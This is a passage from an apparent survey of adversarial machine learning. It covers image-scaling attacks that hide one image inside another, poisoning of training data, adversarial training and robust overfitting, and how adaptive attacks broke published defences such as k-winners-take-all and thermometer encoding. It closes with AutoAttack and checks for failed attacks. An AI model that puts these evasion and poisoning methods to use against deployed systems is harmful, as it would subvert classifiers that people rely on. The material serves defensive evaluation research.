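The cap also limits evasion. If a linear classifier gives a scaled count the weight w, adding any number of copies of that keyword can shift the score by at most |w|. Spam filters that record only whether a word occurs effectively cap each count at one, so repeating "linguistics" a hundred times has the same effect as writing it once.

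Xiao and colleagues chose a cap of 20 because it restricted the attacker without reducing accuracy on clean data. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with similar files, chose 100 to limit the influence of outliers. Neither group reported how different caps performed under attack, so there is little evidence for any particular value. A cap also limits only the influence of each file, not the number of files an attacker can supply. The poisoning attack on LASSO in the previous section succeeded with the cap in place.

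Clipping is still worth doing because it takes little effort and removes the worst case, but the classifier can no longer distinguish a file with 25 copies of a keyword from one with 400.

### Hiding one image inside another

Most image classifiers accept only one size of image. VGG19, a widely used neural network, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the system has to shrink larger photographs first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies pixels at regular intervals and ignores the others. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) shows the danger with a 4 × 4 image that shrinks to 2 × 2. Only four pixels determine the result, so an attacker can fill the other 12 with anything.

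The larger the image, the smaller the share of its pixels an attacker has to change. A photograph of 896 × 896 pixels has to shrink fourfold on each side to fit VGG19. Nearest-neighbour scaling reads one pixel in every 4 × 4 block, so the network receives only 50,176 of the 802,816 pixels, or 6.25%. An attacker can take a photograph of a cat and put the pixels of a small picture of a dog in those positions. A person looking at the full-size image still sees a cat, but the scaled image that the network receives shows a dog.

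Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to a cause that many scaling methods share. Each method calculates an output pixel as a weighted average over a small window of the original image, then moves the window along and repeats the calculation. Let σ be the width of the window and β the distance it moves, which equals the ratio of the old side length to the new one. For a square image, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

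σ² / β²

When β = 4, nearest-neighbour scaling (σ = 1) uses at most 1/16 of the pixels. Bilinear scaling, a smoother method, has σ = 2 in the popular libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow, so it uses at most 1/4. An attacker can reduce this share by submitting a larger image. At β = 10, bilinear scaling uses at most 4% of the pixels.

The true share can be even smaller. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour scaling when the ratio is an odd whole number. So even if the designer chose a smoother method, an attacker may be able to trigger the weakest one by picking a suitable image size.

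To hide a target image T in a source image S, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that solves

minimize ‖Δ‖², subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

where ε is a small tolerance. The classifier does not appear in this problem. The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the output size, and can find out both by sending test images. The finished image then works against any classifier that uses the same scaling. It can also serve for poisoning, because a curator who inspects full-size training images will not see a backdoor trigger that appears only after scaling.

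Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on VGG19 with 600 pairs of images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the network nearly always recognized the hidden image instead of the visible one. They also showed attack images to 36 people, most of whom did not notice the hidden image once the ratio exceeded 5.

### Making every pixel count

Area scaling removes the weakness by averaging all the pixels in each block with equal weight. Suppose that every pixel in a 4 × 4 block has a brightness of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker wants the output to be 200. The attacker only has to raise one pixel by 100 if the system uses nearest-neighbour scaling, but with area scaling the changes to the 16 pixels have to add up to 1,600. Each pixel can rise by at most 155, so the attacker has to alter at least 11 of them. By then the block also looks bright to a person, which reveals the hidden image.

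Quiring and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks on area scaling. One spread small changes over the whole block, and the other rewrote as few pixels as possible. Both got the target image to the network every time, but the target was always visible in the full-size image too. The second attack usually rewrote about half the pixels, and even in the most favourable cases it had to rewrite 28%.

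The software library matters as much as the scaling method. Pillow, another common library, widens its bilinear window as the scaling ratio grows, so it skips no pixels. People always noticed the attacks on Pillow's bilinear scaling, but the same method was vulnerable in OpenCV and TensorFlow.

Averaging can blur details that the classifier needs, and it leaves traces of an attack in the small image. Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter for designers who want to keep another scaling method. Before scaling, the filter replaces each pixel that the scaling would read with the median of the surrounding pixels, excluding any that the scaling would also read. With this filter, the network returned to its original answer on at least 99.6% of the attack images and kept its answer on at least 98.9% of unaltered images. A faster version, which uses a randomly chosen surrounding pixel instead of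 the median, achieved between 88% and 98% on both measures.

An attacker who knew about the median filter had to change roughly 40% of the pixels around each pixel used in scaling, and even changing 20% left clear traces. Few defences in this field hold up so well against an adaptive attack. Quiring and colleagues attribute their success to the simple structure of scaling, which they could analyse completely, unlike that of a neural network.

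### Attacking the scaling and the network together

That success concerned attackers who hide a whole image. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, considered an attacker who hides a slight change that makes the network misclassify the image. This attacker sees only the label the system returns and improves the change over thousands of queries. Earlier attacks of this kind usually targeted the network alone, with images already at its input size. Gao and colleagues instead chose trial changes at that smaller size, then calculated which changes to the large image would produce them after scaling.

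They tested this on 672 × 672 pixel photographs that OpenCV shrank to 224 × 224. The table shows how often the attack succeeded within a fixed limit on the total change, adjusted for image size.

| Attack | After 10,000 queries | After 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 33% | 53% |
| Whole system, without exploiting the scaling | 36% | 60% |
| Whole system, exploiting the scaling | 74% | 90% |
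| Whole system, exploiting the scaling despite the median filter | 39% | 67% |

A designer who tested only the network would therefore badly underestimate the danger. Including the scaling step in the test would hardly help unless the simulated attacker also exploited it.

The median filter had stopped the known attack without fully removing the weakness behind it, and it worked less well here because the attacker no longer needed large changes. Take nine pixels with the values 90, 92, 94, 96, 100, 104, 110, 150 and 200, whose median is 100. To raise the median to 180, as hiding a different image might require, the attacker has to raise four pixels by a total of 256. To raise it to 102, the attacker only has to raise one pixel by 2.

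Gao and colleagues also evaded three methods for detecting scaling attacks, because small changes do not leave the traces these methods rely on. The random filter was the only one of five defences they could not exploit. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel equal weight, as area scaling does.

Randomness is a poor defence by itself. An attacker who knows the network can optimize the average result over many random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation. Gao and colleagues describe randomized preprocessing as easy to defeat in this way. If the system returns only labels, estimating the average would require repeating each query many times. They avoided these repeats by calculating the average effect of the preprocessing on their own computer, which an attacker can do after working out which preprocessing the system uses. The random filter withstood this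 too, because on average it neglects no pixels where an attacker could hide a change. But it removes only the extra advantage that scaling gives the attacker, and the network itself remains as easy to fool as before.

Gao and colleagues found the same problem in a commercial image recognition service run by the Chinese company Tencent. They attacked it using 100 photographs and 3,000 queries for each, which cost $1.18 per photograph. The attack succeeded on 52% of the photographs when it exploited the scaling and on 22% when it did not.

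## From 2018: selecting models by their performance under attack

In the classical cycle, designers choose the algorithm, its settings and when to stop training based on performance on clean data. From about 2018, researchers working on image classifiers increasingly based these choices on performance under attack, to make the network itself harder to fool.

### Small changes that fool accurate models

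The change goes back to two findings from 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented that year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to calculate how an attacker should alter a sample to evade a classifier. The method works on SVMs with curved boundaries and neural networks as well as linear filters. They recommended the method to designers as an aid to choosing models and settings.

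Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), reported that imperceptible changes to an image could alter a network's answer almost at will. The altered images often fooled other networks too, even ones trained on different images. These networks did very well on ordinary test images, so their test performance did not reveal the weakness.

Many people took this for a flaw of deep networks, but as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), linear classifiers have the same problem. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε can shift a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is why fewer features helped against faint noise in Bao and colleagues' test. If the class y is +1 or −1, y·g(x) is positive when the decision is right, and the worst-case margin is

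y·g(x) − ε Σ |wᵢ|

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 1, each weight is 0.001 or −0.001, and ε is 4/255, a barely visible change in brightness. The attacker can then shift the score by about 2.4. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only 0.006, because most contributions cancel.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training a network on the most harmful version of each image. Their problem is

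minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as moving every pixel by at most ε. If S contains only "no change", this is ordinary training. Globerson and Roweis had solved a problem of the same form in 2006, with the deletion of up to K features as the permitted change. Their classifier was linear, so they could calculate the worst deletion exactly. For a neural network there is no such formula, and Mądry and colleagues search for a harmful change instead:

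1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, and move each pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has moved further than ε, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, and go on to the next images.

The search in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and the whole procedure is called adversarial training. With seven repetitions, each weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

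Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. After ordinary training, their network labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly. After adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% when a 20-step PGD attack altered them. The 45.8% is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly under a given attack. On handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network reached 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. A digit network with ordinary training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a much weaker, single-step attack.

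In the experiments, small networks that could learn the digits by ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained adversarially. A designer who picks the smallest network that performs well on unaltered images may therefore pick one that cannot become robust. The choice of simulated attack also matters. When ε was large, networks trained against the single-step attack learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

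PGD finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one permitted, so a low loss does not guarantee that every attack within the limit would fail. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and ended with nearly the same loss each time. This is decent, though not conclusive, evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case.

### What regularization has to do with it

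For a linear classifier, the worst-case margin turns the SVM's loss on a sample into

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + ε Σ |wᵢ|)

The extra term is the LASSO penalty, with ε in place of λ. Such penalties, which keep a model's weights small to prevent overfitting, are called regularization. LASSO adds its penalty regardless of the data, but here the term is inside the maximum, so a sample with a wide enough margin adds nothing to the loss.

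The connection is older than adversarial training. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that an ordinary regularized SVM already solves a worst-case problem. As *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes it out, minimizing

λ‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yₘ g(xₘ))

is equivalent to minimizing

max over δ of Σ max(0, 1 − yₘ g(xₘ − δₘ)), where the sizes of all the δₘ add up to at most λ

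In the second problem, the attacker can move the training samples by a total distance of at most λ. Moving a sample by a distance s raises the total loss by at most s‖w‖, so the attack can add at most λ‖w‖. The attacker reaches this maximum by moving a single sample the full distance λ, if that sample is already on the wrong side of the boundary. The argument needs such a sample, so it holds when no linear boundary separates the training data perfectly. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, distance is the largest shift in any one feature, as in the attack above.

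Designers who regularized their SVMs were thus unintentionally preparing for a small attack. But they usually chose λ, and therefore the strength of that attack, by cross-validation on clean data, which doesn't take attackers into account.

### Deciding when to stop training

Designers of neural networks usually train for as long as they can, because performance on clean test data tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this habit does serious harm in adversarial training, because robust accuracy on the test images peaks and then falls while the loss on the attacked training images keeps decreasing. They called this robust overfitting. The table gives their results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

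| Images | ε | Robust accuracy at its peak | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Gentler schedules gave smoother curves, but robust accuracy still peaked and then fell, and the peak was lower.

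Stopping training at the right moment gained 8.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, as much as years of work on better algorithms seemed to have achieved. One of the best of these algorithms, TRADES, explicitly balances clean errors against errors under attack, and had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain adversarial training by stopping early, with the same type of network and the same attack. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its robust accuracy was only 49.4% when they let it run to the end.

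These comparisons use the test images to find the peak, which makes the scores slightly too high. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for validation, attacked them throughout training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. With a smaller network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set. The validation images have to be attacked because clean accuracy may not peak at the same time as robust accuracy.

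The usual remedies for overfitting did not replace early stopping. The better of two weight penalties ended at 47.0% accuracy under attack, and two methods that vary the training images ended at about 51%. The only addition that clearly helped was 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, with which early stopping reached 59.8%.

### Tuning on poisoned data

Designers choose the length of training by trial, as they do the kernel width γ and the regularization strength λ. In the 2014 intrusion detection experiment, choosing γ by clean performance had given the wrong value. Xiao and colleagues had raised LASSO's error rate tenfold by poisoning 20% of the training set, but they held λ constant as they increased the poison.

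Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, objected that a designer who tunes λ would choose a different value once the data were poisoned. They gave the designer a small set of trusted samples, D_val, and wrote the contest as

min over λ, max over D_p: L(D_val; w\*), where w\* minimizes the regularized loss on D_tr ∪ D_p

D_tr contains the clean training samples and D_p contains the poison samples. The attacker cannot alter D_val but, as a worst case, knows its contents. In each round, a program moves the poison samples to raise the loss on D_val and adjusts λ to lower that loss.

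A small example shows why λ matters. The researchers trained logistic regression on 32 points plus one poison point. Without regularization, the poison point could move the boundary a long way, but with a strong penalty the boundary barely moved. The best λ depended on where the poison point lay, and was largest where it could do the most harm.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extended the earlier tests. Logistic regression and small neural networks were trained to distinguish two kinds of image, such as aeroplanes and frogs, with 5,000 training images, 500 or 1,000 trusted ones, and up to 35% poison. For logistic regression, when the penalty strength λ was tuned once on clean data, the error rate rose steeply with the amount of poison. A very large fixed λ kept the rise moderate but caused more errors when there was no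 attack. Retuning λ on the trusted images avoided most of both problems. In the 2020 tests, a network that distinguished dogs from fish reached 12% error at 16.6% poison with a weak fixed penalty. With a tuned penalty, its error stopped rising once the poison reached about 10%.

A test with a fixed λ therefore overstates the damage to a designer who retunes λ on trusted data. It may not overstate the damage to a designer without such data, because an attacker who poisons the whole collection also influences the choice of λ. The later tests also used images rather than Xiao and colleagues' PDF files, and they do not show how much of the tenfold rise would disappear with retuning.

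Retuning λ limits the errors better than it protects feature selection, because the features with the largest weights still changed as the poison increased, even with a tuned λ. A larger trusted set did not always help, because the simulated attacker could use it as well. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) recommends retuning regularly if the training data come from untrusted sources. This seems right, and it takes less work than most defences.

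### A selection rule and its flaw

Once designers have a clean score and a robust score for each model, they need a way to weigh one against the other. Suppose that model A labels 99% of clean cases and 40% of attacked cases correctly, and that model B manages 97% and 80%. If attackers alter a share q of all cases, the expected accuracies are

A: 0.99(1 − q) + 0.40q = 0.99 − 0.59q

B: 0.97(1 − q) + 0.80q = 0.97 − 0.17q

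B is better when 0.42q is more than 0.02, that is, when q is more than about 4.8%. In general, the threshold is c/(c + r), where c is the clean accuracy B gives up and r is the robust accuracy it gains. If an error on an attacked case does ten times as much harm as any other error, r is multiplied by ten and the threshold drops to 0.5%.

The rule treats q as fixed, but attackers decide how much effort to make after they see which model they face. An attack succeeds 60% of the time against A and 20% against B. If each attempt costs the attacker 0.3 times the value of a success, only A is worth attacking. With A in use, 4% of cases are attacks, so the rule selects A, whose accuracy is 96.6%. But if the designer switched to B, the attacks would stop and accuracy would rise to 97%. Seeing no attacks, the designer would then wrongly conclude from the rule that A was better and switch back, and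 the attacks would resume. The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game went back and forth in much the same way.

Other attackers cause the opposite error. Suppose they keep trying until 60 attacks have succeeded for every 1,000 clean cases. Against A this takes 100 attempts, or 9% of all cases, so the rule recommends B. Against B they make 300 attempts. Both models then let through 60 attacks, but B makes 30 errors on clean cases and A makes only 10. B triples the attackers' work, which may eventually discourage them, but until then the designer is worse off with B.

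The comparison should therefore use a separate q for each model, but q can't be derived from either accuracy figure. The games of 2004 to 2012 were meant to derive the attacker's response, but they relied on assumed costs that were hard to obtain. A designer can at least check whether the same model wins under several plausible responses. If B wins both when attackers give up and when they persist, the exact value of q hardly matters.

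### Do accuracy and robustness have to conflict?

In the example, model B loses two points of clean accuracy, and Mądry and colleagues' network lost about eight. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a loss may be unavoidable, and constructed a problem in which it provably is.

In their problem, the class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of d further, weak features has a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature barely helps to predict the class, but the average of all of them gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 2η = 0.06 toward the other class gives them the values they would typically have for that class. A shift that small hardly changes the first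 feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against this attacker. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. After the attack, a typical sample of class +1 has a first feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. Clean samples of class −1 look the same when their first feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer, and the attacked samples are 19 times as common (0.95/0.05). Each percentage point of clean error on such samples therefore allows up to 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

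*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these are not proper attacks, because the altered sample looks more like a member of the other class. The objection is fair for images, where people judge what the picture shows. It applies less to security, since malware that looks exactly like a harmless program is still malware.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, challenged the argument by checking whether real images resemble the constructed problem. For each image in four collections, they measured the distance to the nearest image of another class, defining distance as the largest difference at any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. After they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest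 distance was at least three times ε in all four collections.

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to any change of size r by choosing the class with the nearest member. An altered image is at most r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least r from every other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these image collections. They blamed the training methods, which left large gaps between performance on training and test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods they tried.

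Yang and colleagues are right that the 2018 theorem does not explain the losses on these images. But they prove only that a good classifier exists, and they do not give a way to train one. Building it would require knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a designer has only a sample. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that, even where a perfect classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from features that an attacker can change.

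The amount of training data also seems to affect the trade-off. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy with the full training sets but raised it with few images, especially for handwritten digits, as one would expect of a form of regularization.

The answer may well differ outside image recognition. With the five-word spam filter from 2014, a spammer who hides "pills", "winner" and "cheap" leaves a message with the same features as a charity's email about "free money". No classifier that sees only those five words can label both correctly, so only better features would remove the conflict.

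### Robust accuracy on public leaderboards

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, has a copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking from about 2024. The top model labelled 93.27% of clean images correctly and 71.07% of attacked ones, at the same ε of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used. Its designers added 50 million synthetic images to the training data. Later entries may have scored higher. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, used 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, the newest of them from 2024.

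Both scores have improved since 2017, when they were 87.3% and 45.8%, which supports Yang and colleagues' view that much of the early loss came from the training methods. The clean score is now close to what ordinary training achieved in 2017. Changes that people barely notice still lower the score by 22 points.

On ImageNet, which is harder, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) remeasured several RobustBench models, using 1,000 images and ε = 4/255. Two of them share the same design and size, but the first scored 75.3% on clean images and 38.8% under AutoAttack, while the second scored 79.1% and 53.1%. A designer should prefer the second, which is better on both measures. A third network scored 75.0% and 53.6%, so it would rank above the second by robust accuracy. By the selection rule, however, it would be the better choice only if attackers altered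 more than about 89% of the images. Its half-point lead could also easily be chance with 1,000 test images.

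## From 2018: making the simulated attack strong and realistic

The robust accuracy figures on a leaderboard depend on the attack as much as on the classifier. A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it still labels correctly after the most harmful change within a given limit. Nobody can try every change, so designers run a particular attack and count its failures. An attack can overlook a harmful change that exists, but it cannot find one that doesn't, so

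true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack within the limit

Apart from chance in the choice of test samples, a weak attack can therefore only make a classifier look safer than it is. If the classifier still labels 80% of the images correctly under attack, it may be robust or the attack may be poor, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Hidden gradients

Most attacks on neural networks resemble PGD and follow the gradient of the loss, so they fail if the gradient is missing or wrong. Suppose a designer rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the image. But an attacker who moves a pixel from 0.52 to 0.56 changes the network's input to 0.6, so the harmful change still exists even though PGD can't find it.

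Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this problem was common. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of each had argued that it withstood an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were adversarial training and a variant of it.

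Athalye and colleagues found three causes of unhelpful gradients and a way for the attacker to get around each. The first is an operation without a useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker keeps the real operation when calculating the network's answer, but replaces it with a similar smooth function when calculating the gradient. For rounding, the replacement function leaves the pixel unchanged. The second cause is randomness, such as randomized preprocessing, which the attacker can average out by expectation over transformation. The third is a long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker instead searches over other variables that determine the image, chosen so that the chain leaves the image unchanged.

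One of the defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. When Athalye and colleagues averaged over the choices, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the designers' attack, then lowered it to 30% with a stronger attack of their own. A network with adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool, probably because it had been trained against only the weaker attack.

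The designers' own results already contained a clue. Images made to fool a different network had lowered the accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% under an attack with full knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge could have used those same images, so the attack behind the 80% was clearly not the best available. Athalye and colleagues list this and four similar warning signs:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
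- An attack that cannot see the network does better than one that can.
- An attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the attack's success.

In each case an attacker with more options did no better, or did worse, so the attack failed to make good use of them. Designers can check for most of these signs with little extra work.

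### Defences that had passed adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues urged designers to test each defence with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and almost all were by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques.

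Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the study gives no failure rate for defences in general. But they made the selection before they knew the results, and they reported every result. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The study is therefore strong evidence that an adaptive test by a defence's own designers is not enough.

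One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to hide gradients. Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next. This defence keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the list 5, 3, 2.9, 1 becomes 5, 3, 0, 0. If a tiny change to the image raises 2.9 to 3.1, the list becomes 5, 0, 3.1, 0, and the next layer receives something quite different. The loss therefore jumps whenever the image changes slightly, and the gradient at one point gives almost no information about the loss nearby.

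On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the designers reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They ran gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also tried images made to fool a separately trained copy of the network, and considered this the strongest test available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside.

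They began by running PGD for 400 steps. The loss went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find harmful images by luck. They then plotted the loss along a random direction and saw flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. The slope on a flat stretch was useless, but the average slope over a wider area might still point the right way. Their final attack works as follows:

1. Add small random changes to the current image, 20,000 times in all.
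2. Calculate the gradient for each version and take the average.
3. Move the image in that direction, staying within the limit.
4. Repeat these steps 100 times.

With k-winners-take-all, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, and the ordinarily trained network's fell to zero. The same type of network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. K-winners-take-all therefore cancelled nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, whereas thermometer encoding had cancelled about a third of it.

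Other defences survived their first tests for different reasons. One used a separate detector for each class and assigned the image to the class with the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 5 and the others score 2 and 1. An attack that adds 3 to every score raises the highest wrong score from 2 to 5, but the right class now scores 8, so the decision doesn't change. Tramèr and colleagues instead tried to raise each wrong class's score above all the others in turn, which lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. They had expected this defence to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

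A third defence used so much randomness that it mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it by submitting an image repeatedly. For a fourth defence, the designers' version of PGD omitted the step that changes every pixel by a fixed amount. When the network was confident, the gradient could be as small as 0.00001, so the attack hardly changed the image.

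Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the language-model defences they tested.

### A standard set of attacks

If every defence needs its own attack, it is hard for designers to compare two defences or to tell whether a test was careful. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench ranking, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Its settings are fixed, so a designer cannot weaken it by choosing them badly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

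Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the input. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack, so hidden gradients do not stop it.

One of the PGD versions also has a new loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient close to zero when the network is very confident. A designer could multiply all the network's scores by 1,000 without changing a single decision, and the computer might then round the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein start from the following loss, where z_y is the score of the true class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores:

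−(z_y − highest score among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this fraction unchanged. The choice of attack can greatly change the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 81.3% of clean images correctly and 79.7% under PGD with cross-entropy, so it looked highly robust, but its accuracy fell to 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Mądry and colleagues' network held up well, with a robust accuracy of 44.0%.

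For a network with k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy under attack from 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack alone lowered it to 20.4%, while the attack that looks for the smallest change had no effect. This is a good argument for combining different kinds of attack. But the tailored attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network with the same defence to almost zero, so even a varied standard set can be far from the worst case. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, which seems the right use for it.

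### Checking the attack itself

When an attack fails, designers can look for bugs in it, as software developers do when a program gives a suspicious result. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns the known problems and two new ones into six automatic warnings, each with a remedy.

| Warning | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or the computer cannot calculate it | Use a smooth stand-in for the troublesome operation |
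| The loss varies by 10% or more at points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| The attack found a harmful image on the way but returned a harmless one | Return the best image found |
| The attack was still making progress in its last ten steps | Take more steps, or larger ones |
| The attack fooled a simplified copy but not the real system | Include every part of the system in the attack |
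| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The third problem appeared in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the network, so designers who used it may have reported too high a robust accuracy without making a mistake themselves.

Pintor and colleagues applied the remedies to several defences that other researchers had already broken, using 100 test images for each. One defence combined several networks, and its accuracy fell from 48% to zero when they changed only the number of PGD steps, from 10 to 100. Another trained the network to give such extreme scores that the gradient disappeared, and the repaired attack cut its accuracy from 95% to 1%. The accuracy of k-winners-take-all fell from 67% to 9% in their set-up. Two of the warnings were still active after that repair.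 This was correct because the tailored attack had shown that the accuracy could go lower.

The first four remedies are fairly mechanical. The last two require someone to design a better loss or a better copy of the system, so designers can use the method to find out when they need an expert, but not as a substitute for one.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six respected image classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, with the two PGD versions from AutoAttack. All six triggered the last warning. For five of them, the attack failed on between two and five of ten images even when it could change the image without limit. Pintor and colleagues fairly call all six evaluations unreliable, since an attacker who can replace the whole picture must be able to change the answer. But the warning does not measure how far robust accuracy would fall under a better attack, and ten images per model is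 a small sample. They also point out that an evaluation without warnings may still be unreliable, because an attack can fail for a reason nobody has thought of yet.

Even the name of an attack says less than one would think. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. They ranked the attacks by a score based on the security evaluation curve, the same tool that Biggio and colleagues had used to compare classifiers. For each image, they took the smallest harmful change that any of the attacks had found, and so built the curve of an ideal attack. The score of a real attack is

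(ρε₀ − area under its curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the ideal curve)

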